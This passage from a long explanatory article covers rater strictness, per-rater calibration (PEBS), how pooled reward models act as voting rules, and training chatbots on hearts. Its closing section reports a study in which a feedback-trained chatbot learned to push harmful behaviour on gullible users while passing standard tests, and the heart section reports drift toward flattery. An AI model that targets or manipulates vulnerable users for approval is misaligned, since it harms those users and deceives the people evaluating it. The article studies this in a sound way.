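Severity also changed when a company updated its model. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the Brazilian essays' scores by 133 points on average, which a school could mistake for a decline in its pupils' writing. The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine of their models were more likely than the median human rater to mark comments as hateful.

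Sunkavalli then tested how much a correction helps. Without one, the models' typical error was 191 points. Subtracting each model's average bias, estimated from 10 essays with human scores, reduced the error to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Adjusting the slope as well reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained. Some of it probably comes from noise in the human scores, but much of it comes from the models and the humans disagreeing about which essays are better, which a correction for strictness can't fix.

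Severity also sometimes varied with essay quality instead of being a constant offset. The models were harsher towards better essays on two of the four English sets, and harsher towards weaker ones on another set.

### A slope and an offset for each person

Chatbot ratings pose a further difficulty because people usually rate answers to their own questions. PRISM is one of the few datasets that record many ratings from each of many identified people. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), each participant wrote an opening prompt, read up to four replies from different models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies to rate at each turn.

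*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* explains that a slider, unlike a simple choice, can capture how much better one reply is than another. Its slider recorded scores from 1 to 100 but hid them so that participants wouldn't anchor on their earlier ones. But because participants wrote their own prompts, they seldom rated the same reply, which leaves a many-facet Rasch model little overlap for estimating how strictly each person rates.

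Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, gets around this by using a reward model as a common yardstick. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. Raj trained one reward model on the pooled preferences, then fitted a line for each person:

person's score = α × (reward model's score) + β + noise

The offset, β, is the score the person gives to a reply that the reward model scores at zero. Strict people have a low β. The slope, α, is how much the person's score rises when the reward model's score rises by one.

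Someone with only a few ratings gives a very uncertain line. *Shrinkage* pulls each person's estimate towards the population average, more strongly the less data that person has given:

final estimate = ω × (person's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (population average)

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between people, and V is the variance of this person's own estimate. V falls as the person rates more replies, so ω rises towards 1. Raj's estimates for PRISM imply that someone with five ratings keeps about half of their deviation from the average offset, while someone with 45 keeps about 90%.

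Raj tested the method on 1,394 participants, predicting ratings that it hadn't used to fit their lines.

| Method | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model's scores without calibration | 27.13 |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate slope and offset for each person, without shrinkage | 23.73 |
| A separate slope and offset for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

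The fall from 25.52 to 23.33 is an improvement of 8.58%. The improvement was 9.66% on a dataset of harm ratings, but only 5.88% when Raj predicted the ratings in entire conversations that the method hadn't seen. Age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English explained almost none of the differences between people's lines, so knowing these traits was no substitute for knowing a person's line.

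Shrinkage also reduces how many ratings each person must give. It began to beat the shared line at about five ratings per person, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 to match it. With around three ratings, the shrunken estimates did worse than the shared line, so Raj recommends using the shared line until someone has given five.

Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting the offsets, which improved predictions by 7.46% on its own, compared with 0.74% for correcting only the slopes. The offset correction helped even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores so that they held no information. So PEBS mostly learns how high a person's ratings tend to be, which helps predict their next rating but reveals little about what they love.

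### Why the order of the answers doesn't change

The reward model picked the preferred reply in 68.34% of pairs with the shared line, and in exactly the same share with PEBS. This has to be so. As long as a person's slope α is positive,

α × r₁ + β > α × r₂ + β exactly when r₁ > r₂

Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can't reverse an order, and only one of the 1,394 participants had a slope below zero, and only slightly. So if the shared reward model scores P above R, PEBS will correct for Ana's strictness by predicting lower scores for both answers, but it will still predict that she prefers P, even if she prefers R.

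The corrected scores can still affect training, which often depends on how far apart two answers score as well as which scores higher. When Raj used corrected scores to relabel the comparisons and trained new models on them, accuracy on people who had provided no training data rose by about 9 percentage points for one model and 13 for another. The 9-point gain comes from a single training run.

PEBS barely worked on MultiPref, a dataset in which people state their preferences on a five-point scale. Raj's formula predicted an improvement of about 18%, but the actual figure was 0.47%. The mathematics assumes that scores follow a smooth bell curve, but a five-point scale has only five values. A heart or a thumbs-up has only two, so the gains on PRISM's slider probably wouldn't carry over without a different model.

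### Who pays for shrinkage

For 392 participants (28.1%), PEBS predicted ratings less accurately than the shared line did. Raj warns that shrinkage can be wrong for "the rare true-extreme rater", especially one with few ratings. When such people matter to a decision, Raj recommends a "minority-rater audit", which would check how well the method works for them instead of relying on the overall average.

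The pull toward the average can be strong. Suppose the true offsets vary between people with variance τ² = 1, and a person's own estimate has variance V = 4. Then ω = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the estimate after shrinkage keeps, on average, only 20% of the person's true deviation. Someone who is 3 units stricter than average will, on average, appear only 0.6 units stricter.

If d is a person's true distance from the average, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is

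ω²V + (1 − ω)²d²

The first part of the error comes from noise in the person's ratings, and the second comes from the pull towards the average. The error is d² if we ignore the person's own ratings and V if we rely on them completely.

| True distance from average | Error using the population average | Error with shrinkage | Error using only the person's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 4 |
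| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.92 | 4 |

In this example, someone 3 units from the average is better off with shrinkage than with the population average, but would do better still with an estimate based only on their own ratings. A typical person does worse with shrinkage than with the population average, because their estimate picks up a little noise. So the 28.1% in Raj's test probably includes many ordinary raters, as well as people whose few test ratings happened to be unusual. It doesn't mean that 28.1% of people are extreme, or that extreme people would be better off without PEBS. Extreme people do have the largest remaining error, 5.92 compared with 0.80 for someone 1 unit from the average.

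More ratings would help the person. If V is 4 after five ratings, it falls to about 1 after 20, and the person keeps 50% of their true deviation. After 80 ratings, V falls to about 0.25 and they keep 80%.

### When a low average isn't strictness

All of these corrections can mistake something else for strictness. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Less Can Be More*, list three things that shape a person's ratings: which items they choose, which of those they rate, and how they use the scale. Subtracting the person's mean rating removes all three at once. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues describe a shopper who gives the top rating to everything they buy. Subtracting the mean treats this person as easy to please and a 4 from them as a negative rating, but they may be hard to please and buy only what they are sure to like.

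Wadbude and colleagues tried to allow for the items. Instead of comparing a reviewer's scores with the reviewer's own mean, one of their methods compares each score with the average that the same product received from everyone:

reviewer's bias = average of (reviewer's score − product's average score)

Reviewing only bad products no longer makes someone look strict, but having unusual taste still does. Ana's scores are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 points below the average for P, Q and S, and 0.9 above it for R, which gives her a bias of −1.125. Removing that bias turns her 2 for P into 3.1. The new number is fairer if she is strict, but if she used the scale as everyone else does and disliked P, the correction has hidden her dislike.

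Tests of prediction accuracy don't show whether reviewers score as they do because of strictness, taste or the products they choose. On Amazon food reviews, standardising by the reviewer's own mean and spread gave a typical error of 0.55 stars, while comparing with product averages gave 0.67. On electronics and films, the two methods had almost the same error. Both methods add the reviewer's correction back when they predict a new score, so a small error shows only that reviewers go on scoring as they did before. The offsets in PEBS have the same limitation.

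Some evidence suggests that correcting the mean isn't enough for people who rate low. Sun and colleagues divided 6,724 users of the film site MovieLens by whether more than 30% of their ratings were 3 stars or below. They tested a recommender that predicts from similar users and already adjusts for each person's mean. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.643 for the users who rated generously and 0.288 for the others. Much of that gap may arise because a list of eight films will contain fewer hits for someone who likes fewer films. But training the recommender only on the low raters raised their score to 0.332, even though it had less data. This suggests that the low raters differed from the generous users in more than their average rating.

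The harm from a mistaken correction depends on how the scores are used. Subtracting Ana's mean doesn't change which of the four answers she likes best, so it is harmless when a system chooses among answers for her alone. But if a company wants to know how well its chatbot serves her, and her average is low because the answers rarely suit her, the correction sets her average to zero, the same as everyone else's, and removes the evidence that she is badly served.

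Asking people to compare items removes the need to choose a correction. If Ana says she prefers R to P, her mean and spread don't affect the comparison, and nobody has to decide whether her 2 came from strict rating or a low opinion of the item. Nikolakopoulos and colleagues write that an item that is preferred to another "remains so regardless of the rating scale".

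## What a reward model learns when comparisons are pooled

Even with comparisons, a pooled reward model has to combine people's differing preferences. Developers usually think of this step as estimating how good each answer is. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that it also works as a voting rule when people disagree.

### The Borda count

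Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved which voting rule it is. Suppose people compare every pair of answers equally often, the data are unlimited, and the model can give each answer any score. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons then ranks the answers by their *Borda count*, named after an 18th-century French mathematician:

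BC(a) = the average, over all answers b, of P(a is preferred to b)

The probability is taken over everyone in the data, and an answer ties with itself, which counts as half a win.

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons gives higher scores to answers that win more often. This follows because training adjusts each answer's score until the model's predicted win rate for it, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

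Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college. If seeing the information costs 80% of users 1 unit of benefit each and gives the other 20% a benefit of 20 units each, showing it produces an average gain of 3.2 units per user, even though most users would prefer not to see it.

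Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which removes the preference of a lone dissenter like Ana from the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win, which is called the Copeland rule.

### Each person contributes a percentile

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show what one person adds to the total. Call the value that a person places on an answer its *utility*. If each person always chooses the answer with the higher utility, then

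BC(a) = the average, over people, of the percentile of a among that person's own utilities

The percentile is the share of answers the person values less than a, counting each tie as half. In the example of Ana and the nine generous raters, it works out as follows.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile for each of the nine | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| Percentile for Ana | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.375 |
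| Borda count | 0.825 | 0.488 | 0.538 | 0.150 |

P wins again. R would win only if at least five of the ten people had Ana's tastes, compared with three under a plain average of the ratings and four after standardising.

The same identity shows how pooling treats selective people in general. Take someone who loves a share p of all answers equally and is indifferent among the rest. A loved answer beats the unloved ones and ties with the other loved ones, so its percentile is (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. An unloved answer ties with the other unloved ones and loses to the rest, so its percentile is (1 − p)/2. The gap is

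(1 − p/2) − (1 − p)/2 = 1/2

and p has dropped out. Someone who loves half of all answers places them at 0.75 and the others at 0.25. Someone who loves 1% places them at 0.995 and the others at 0.495. Pooled comparisons therefore cancel severity, much as mean-centring does: a selective person's love for an answer counts exactly as much as anyone else's. It also counts the same whether the person likes the answer a little better than the others or vastly better. *Preference intensity*, meaning how much better one option is for a person, has no place in the formula.

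People are rarely indifferent among everything they don't love, and this makes the problem worse for a selective person. Suppose Ana can rank 100 answers without ties, loves the first, and finds the other 99 passable. Her favourite has a percentile of 0.995 and her second choice has 0.985. Moving from her second choice to the answer she loves raises the percentile by 0.01, the same as moving from her 51st choice to her 50th.

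Her comparisons also rarely include an answer she loves. If she loves 1% of answers, only about 2% of random pairs contain one (1 − 0.99² = 0.0199). Of 1,000 comparisons she makes, about 20 involve an answer she loves, and the other 980 record faint preferences or random choices. Someone who loves half of all answers would compare one they love with one they don't in about 500 of 1,000 pairs.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptance over deep support. An answer that nobody minds can beat one that some people love and others dislike, and critics have long complained that the rule rewards blandness.

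### Nine mild preferences against one strong one

People don't always choose the answer they value more, especially when they value the two answers almost equally. If each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that person's own utilities, the pooled comparisons reflect some of the strength of people's preferences, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently.

Suppose nine people prefer P to R by 0.5 and Ana prefers R to P by 10. Each of the nine chooses P with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62, and Ana almost never does. The pooled chance of choosing P is

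0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.00005 = 0.56

so the reward model scores P higher by log(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. Average utility favours R, by (10 − 9 × 0.5)/10 = 0.55. The table varies the strength of Ana's preference and leaves everything else alone.

| Ana prefers R by | Pooled chance of choosing P | P's lead in the reward model | P's lead in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.565 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
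| 5 | 0.561 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 0.560 | 0.24 | −0.55 |
| 100 | 0.560 | 0.24 | −9.55 |

When all the preferences are mild, the reward model is almost exactly right. Once Ana's preference reaches about 5, she chooses R nearly every time, so a stronger preference would barely change the comparisons the reward model learns from.

Reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, can enlarge the mistake. In the standard mathematical account, which Halpern and colleagues set out, it multiplies an answer's original probability by an exponential of its score. If the language model starts out giving P and R equally often, and training multiplies scores by 10 before taking the exponential, P's lead of 0.24 raises its share from 50% to 92%.

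### When pooling recovers average utility

Each person's utility for an answer differs from the average by some amount. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled model ranks answers by average utility if these differences are independent across answers and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every answer. Bell-shaped and uniform distributions both qualify.

Pooling works if people disagree about every answer to a similar degree. It can fail when they disagree slightly about most answers and sharply about a few, as we should expect if selective people love a few things that others don't care about. It can fail even when most people choose the answer with the higher average utility in every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct such a case, in which the fitted model puts two answers in the wrong order.

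They prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. In the two-answer example, if everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, 90% of choices go to P whether Ana prefers R by 0.1 or by 10. Average utility favours P in the first case and R in the second, so any method that uses only the choices must be wrong in one of them.

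The difficulty remains when choices are noisy. A pooled 0.56 chance of choosing P can come from nine lukewarm people and Ana, or from ten people who all prefer P by 0.24. Asking Ana the same question many times would distinguish the two cases, since she would choose R every time, but the system would need to know which answers were hers.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which people prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two to one. Giving each answer a single score contradicts at least one of these results. They also show that a reward model that can distinguish more answers may expose more such cycles, so a more detailed model doesn't always fit pooled preferences better.

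### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility people can lose. They define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 5 means people may get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

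Their bounds depend on β, which measures how consistently people choose. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. The table gives their results for particular methods when β is large.

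| Method | Language model free to change | Language model kept close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least about β/2 | at least about β/2 |
| Pooled reward model | at least about β, at most of order β² | can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |

The distortion of a pooled reward model has no upper limit when the two answers in a pair are drawn in a correlated way. Nash learning uses a game instead of scores. Two players each offer a mix of answers, and the method looks for the mix that no rival mix would beat in a vote. No method can have lower distortion in the worst case.

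The two-answer case fits this framework with β = 10. Ana values R at 1 and P at 0, while the other nine value P at 0.05 and R at 0. The average utility is 0.045 for P and 0.1 for R, a ratio of 2.2. If 19 people in 100 shared Ana's values, P would still win and the ratio would be 4.7, close to the limit of 5. Nash learning wouldn't help Ana, because with only two answers it picks the one that wins the vote, which is P.

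### Following the majority on each pair

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) analyse the same bias in *The Sign Estimator*. Under some simplifying assumptions, the pooled model recovers a weighted average of people's tastes in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. Someone who chooses P 62% of the time has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.24 on that pair, while Ana's is 0.00005. A person's weight falls as their preference grows, but the product of the two levels off, so a very decided person has a limited but nonzero influence, as in the table above. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the people with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit.

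Their remedy, the *sign estimator*, trains the reward model only to score the more frequently chosen answer higher in as many comparisons as possible, whereas the usual method trains it to match the percentage of people who prefer each answer. They prove that this recovers the order of average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric, so that for everyone who values an answer more than average, someone else values it less by the same amount.

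To test the sign estimator, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini play 200 people, using summaries of their answers to about 500 survey questions. The simulated people judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The standard method's estimate of average taste pointed 63° away from the true direction, and the sign estimator's pointed 41° away. The standard estimate disagreed with true average utility on 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. The simulated people's tastes weren't perfectly symmetric, so the sign estimator tolerates some departure from the symmetry it assumes.

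However, the assumption fits selective people poorly. If 1 person in 100 adores an answer and the other 99 find it ordinary, nobody dislikes it enough to balance the one who adores it. In the two-answer case, the sign estimator ranks P first because 56% of choices favour it.

### Asking people how much better an answer is

Because comparisons leave out intensity, the most direct repair is to ask for it. Meta did so for its Llama 2 models, as Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe. Annotators recorded whether the chosen answer was, for example, significantly or only slightly better, and the training loss included a *margin*, m, that was larger for stronger preferences:

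loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

A larger margin pushes the two scores further apart, but no margin is large enough to put R ahead of P in the two-answer case. If Ana's comparisons have a margin of 1 and the others have none, P's lead falls from 0.24 to 0.15. Even an enormous margin leaves P ahead by 0.05, because this loss limits how much any single comparison can affect the scores.

Padmakumar and colleagues had no strength labels for their data, so they asked a language model to judge each pair ten times and based the margin on how lopsided the votes were. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63, though the whole test had only 150 examples. This margin measures agreement within a group, which can be the opposite of what a selective person needs. For example,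 a nine-to-one vote against Ana's favourite gives a margin of 0.8 in favour of P.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They argue that intensity matters even when there is only one person to please. A model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt may be far better than a model with slightly nicer wording on two others, yet it loses two comparisons to one. They collected more than 25,000 judgments and trained the score difference to match the stated amount, w:

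loss = (r(new answer) − r(old answer) − w)²

Training with squared error makes the model average the amounts instead of counting votes. In the two-answer case, if the amounts matched the utilities, R would correctly score 0.55 higher than the other answer.

In one experiment, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so the researchers could also ask which model each annotator preferred overall. Training on the amounts annotators named selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on plain choices. In a larger test with real annotations, the two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When the researchers gave more weight to comparisons with larger amounts, training on amounts scored 56.7% and training on choices 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%),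 so it gained on the important cases partly by losing accuracy on minor ones. Annotators reported that naming an amount took only 6–10% longer.

People didn't pay the amounts they named, and a rich person may name a larger amount than a poor one for the same benefit. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This has the same effect as standardising likes. A strong preference from someone who loves 1% of answers and is indifferent among the rest would count about five times as much as one from someone who loves half. They don't say whether that would be fair, since they treat the labels as evidence of a single developer's preference.

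Coarse strength labels are harder to average. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the labels in HelpSteer3, a public dataset of comparisons. When several annotators agreed on which answer was better, another annotator was more likely to agree with them if their labels were stronger. But this doesn't show that the steps between labels are equal, so we can't assume that two "slightly better" labels add up to one "much better".

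### Inferring strength without asking

How long people take to choose may reveal how strongly they feel. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. When the preference is stronger, the evidence reaches the threshold sooner. They prove that choices and response times together can recover average utility, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which covers choices alone.

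The real data came from 98 people choosing between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The new estimate had a similarity of about 0.998 to the true average preference, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.993–0.994 for the estimate from choices alone. The improvement is small because the usual method already did well. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a selective person who reads both answers carefully before choosing would appear to have weak preferences. Standard datasets for training chatbots don't record response times.

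*ResponseRank* (2025) groups similar comparisons and uses only the order of preference-strength signals, such as response time, within each group, so it relies less on their exact size. If each group held only one person's comparisons, a habitually slow reader would no longer be mistaken for an indifferent one.

*MixDPO* needs no extra data. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO multiplies every difference in score by the same fixed number, β, which sets how sharply people distinguish between answers. MixDPO draws β from a distribution and learns the distribution's shape during training:

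loss = −log [average over β of σ(β × score difference)]

The researchers tried two families of distribution, lognormal and gamma. A language model judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the same model before preference training.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
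| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The gains on PRISM fit the idea that MixDPO helps when people differ, since PRISM's participants are much more varied. The gamma version did much worse than DPO on Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, so the choice of distribution matters.

β is always positive, though. People can differ in how sharply they respond to quality but not in what they consider good, a limitation that Imai and colleagues acknowledge. If the model scores P above R, it has to treat every choice of R as noise. Ana's strong preference then looks like a mistake, and since P wins 56% of the pooled choices, MixDPO also puts P first.

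### Scores that include a spread

A reward model can also estimate how much people disagree about an answer. The *distributional* reward models of Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a range of possible scores. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s:

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Another version gives each answer a probability for each of several fixed scores.

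Both versions were tested on the Anthropic data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. In the bell-curve version, the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when the two were combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the model had detected the disagreement in it.

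The researchers then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, which penalises answers that divide people. An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick chatbots. With the fixed-score version, this fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This caution is useful when people disagree about safety, but applied to taste, the same rule would penalise answers that a few people love and others don't.

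The estimated spread is also hard to interpret. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. Their solution adds two labels, called *anchors*, which record whether an answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars stand at τ₁ and τ₂, the chances of clearing them determine both unknowns:

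s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

where z₁ and z₂ are the two chances converted into standard deviations. Put the bars at 0 and 1. An answer that clears the low bar 97.7% of the time and the high bar 2.3% of the time has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so almost everyone finds it middling. An answer that clears them 60% and 40% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of almost 2, so many people love it and many dislike it.

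Fang and colleagues trained such models on four datasets in which annotators disagreed. A small Llama model trained on MultiPref had a RewardBench accuracy of 71.7% as an ordinary reward model, 73.2% as a bell-curve model without anchors, and 78.4–82.1% as a bell-curve model with anchors. The ordinary model scored 59.3% on a second benchmark, PPE-P, and beat at least two of the three anchored versions, which scored 56.3% and 58.2%. Training with half of the anchor labels preserved most of the gain on RewardBench.

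The anchors in these tests came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, so they can't show how many people would love an answer. People could supply the anchors instead by judging whether an answer meets a high standard. This is close to asking for a strong approval, but each person would set their own standard, so differences in severity would affect the data again. Even a perfect estimate of the spread would show only that some people love an answer, not whether Ana does.

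### The case for ignoring intensity

Limiting the influence of strong preferences helps keep one person from outweighing many others. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". If a system averaged stated intensities, someone who reported a preference of 1,000 would outweigh 1,999 people who each preferred the other answer by 0.5. That person might be a fanatic, or might have learned that exaggeration works. In a pooled log of ten people's comparisons, no one can move the overall chance of choosing P by more than 10 percentage points.

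This is a good argument for some limit, but a limit would restrain a fanatic and a student who needs the Pell Grant alike, since both have strong preferences that most people don't share. The argument also doesn't establish where the limit should be. If a developer averaged intensities but capped each at 3, P would lead by 0.15 in the two-answer case. With a cap of 5, R would lead by 0.05. A developer who sets a cap has to decide how far one person's strong preference may outweigh several mild ones. A pooled Bradley-Terry model also has a limit, but it comes from the shape of the logistic curve, not from a judgment about fairness.

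## Training directly on likes, hearts and thumbs-up

Users of a live chatbot rarely compare two answers side by side, but some press hearts or thumbs, and companies can train models directly on those reactions. A person's influence then depends on how many hearts they give, so people who approve freely have more influence than people who rarely approve.

Suppose 1,000 people each see 1,000 messages. Of these people, 900 are selective and heart 1 message each, while the other 100 are generous and heart 50 each. The selective people give 900 hearts in total and the generous people give 5,000, so a tenth of the people supply 85% of the hearts (5,000 / 5,900).

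The simplest reward model is a classifier that estimates the chance that a message gets a heart. Its estimates follow the share of messages that got hearts, regardless of who gave them, so they favour the taste of people who click often, as in the earlier example of terse and friendly answers. Suppose half of the messages are warm and half are terse, the generous people heart only warm ones, and the selective people heart only terse ones. Warm messages then get hearts 1% of the time (5,000 of 500,000) and terse ones 0.18% of the time (900 of 500,000). The classifier therefore scores warm messages higher, although nine in ten people prefer terse ones.

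Ana's favourite lost in the pooled comparisons because nine people outnumbered her. Here, the selective people's preference for terse messages loses even though they are the majority. Terse messages would get more hearts only if selective people outnumbered generous people by more than 50 to 1.

The imbalance is mainly a problem when people who approve more often also have different taste from selective people. If both groups liked the same messages, it would do little harm, and the more frequent approvers' hearts would supply many examples of what selective people also enjoy.

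### Meta's experiment with hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on hearts from users of the Meta AI chatbot. Users could press and hold a message to give it a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more closely linked to whether new users were still active in their second week.

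They built a set of a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, so that the classifier had enough hearts to learn from. Every message without a heart counted as a negative, although a missing heart is weak evidence of dislike. Raising the share of hearts increases the estimated chance of a heart for all kinds of message, but it doesn't change which kinds score highest or who gave the hearts. In the example above, the generous people would still supply 85% of the hearts.

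In tests on later conversations, the classifier had an 85% chance of scoring a random message with a heart above a random message without one. Part of that success could come from recognising the kind of user who gives hearts. In the example population, a classifier given only each person's group would reach 88%, counting ties as half. Meta's classifier didn't receive the user's identity, but it received up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, which may reveal a good deal about the user.

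Another test is harder to explain that way. Han and colleagues used the classifier to score ten versions of the chatbot on their replies to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score was then compared with the change in the rate of hearts when users tried it, and the correlation was 0.95. Since the prompts were the same for every version, the classifier must have learned something about which replies attract hearts.

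But it predicts the total. In the example population, total hearts would rise by 28% if the generous people gave 7,100 instead of 5,000 and the selective people gave 450 instead of 900. A company that tracked only the total would see a clear success, even though the selective people, who are nine in ten users, found half as much that they loved.

The researchers then trained chat models on three reward models at once, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts.

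| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. At a starting rate of 0.1%, a 28% rise means about 280 more hearts per million messages. The significance test treated every prompt as independent, but one user can give many hearts, so the uncertainty is larger than the test implies. The 9.7% gain would no longer be significant if the standard error were 10% larger, while the 28% gain would remain significant unless the standard error roughly tripled.

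Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but those percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret, since it corresponds to a preference rate. The fall from 1.53 to 1.28 implies that annotators would prefer an average answer from the original version to one from the version trained most heavily on hearts about 56% of the time.

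"Bye" became more common because people often give a heart as they leave, which made messages containing the word twice as likely as others to get one. The heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed something unclear. The chatbot also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Someone who wants terse, technical answers would probably like this chatbot less, but if they used to heart one message in 1,000, losing their hearts would barely change the total.

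The classifier predicts hearts without information about who gives them. If a selective person and a habitual one heart the same reply in the same conversation, they produce identical training examples, even though the selective person's heart may be much stronger evidence of delight.

Engineers on a later Meta project decided not to use such classifiers as a direct target for reinforcement learning. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative labels also varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier could improve its predictions by identifying the use rather than the quality of the reply. The engineers used the thumbs-up classifier only to help choose among sampled replies, and took their main reward from comparisons by trained annotators.

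### When the conversation reveals who is asking

A pooled model can still treat people differently if their messages show what kind of person they are. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Most users rewarded sound advice. The rest were "gameable", meaning they gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Each user had a short background that described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

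The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users and to behave properly with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were gameable. This also happened when the backgrounds didn't describe anyone as gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups. The chatbot scored about the same as before training on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

Pooling didn't erase what was distinctive about the 2%, because the chatbot could please them without displeasing anyone else. In principle, it could learn a selective person's taste in the same way if their messages gave enough clues. However, the simulation generated feedback for the 2% just as it did for everyone else, whereas each selective person in the example above gives a fiftieth as many hearts as a generous one. The experiment also simulated its users, so it can't show how many real users are gameable.

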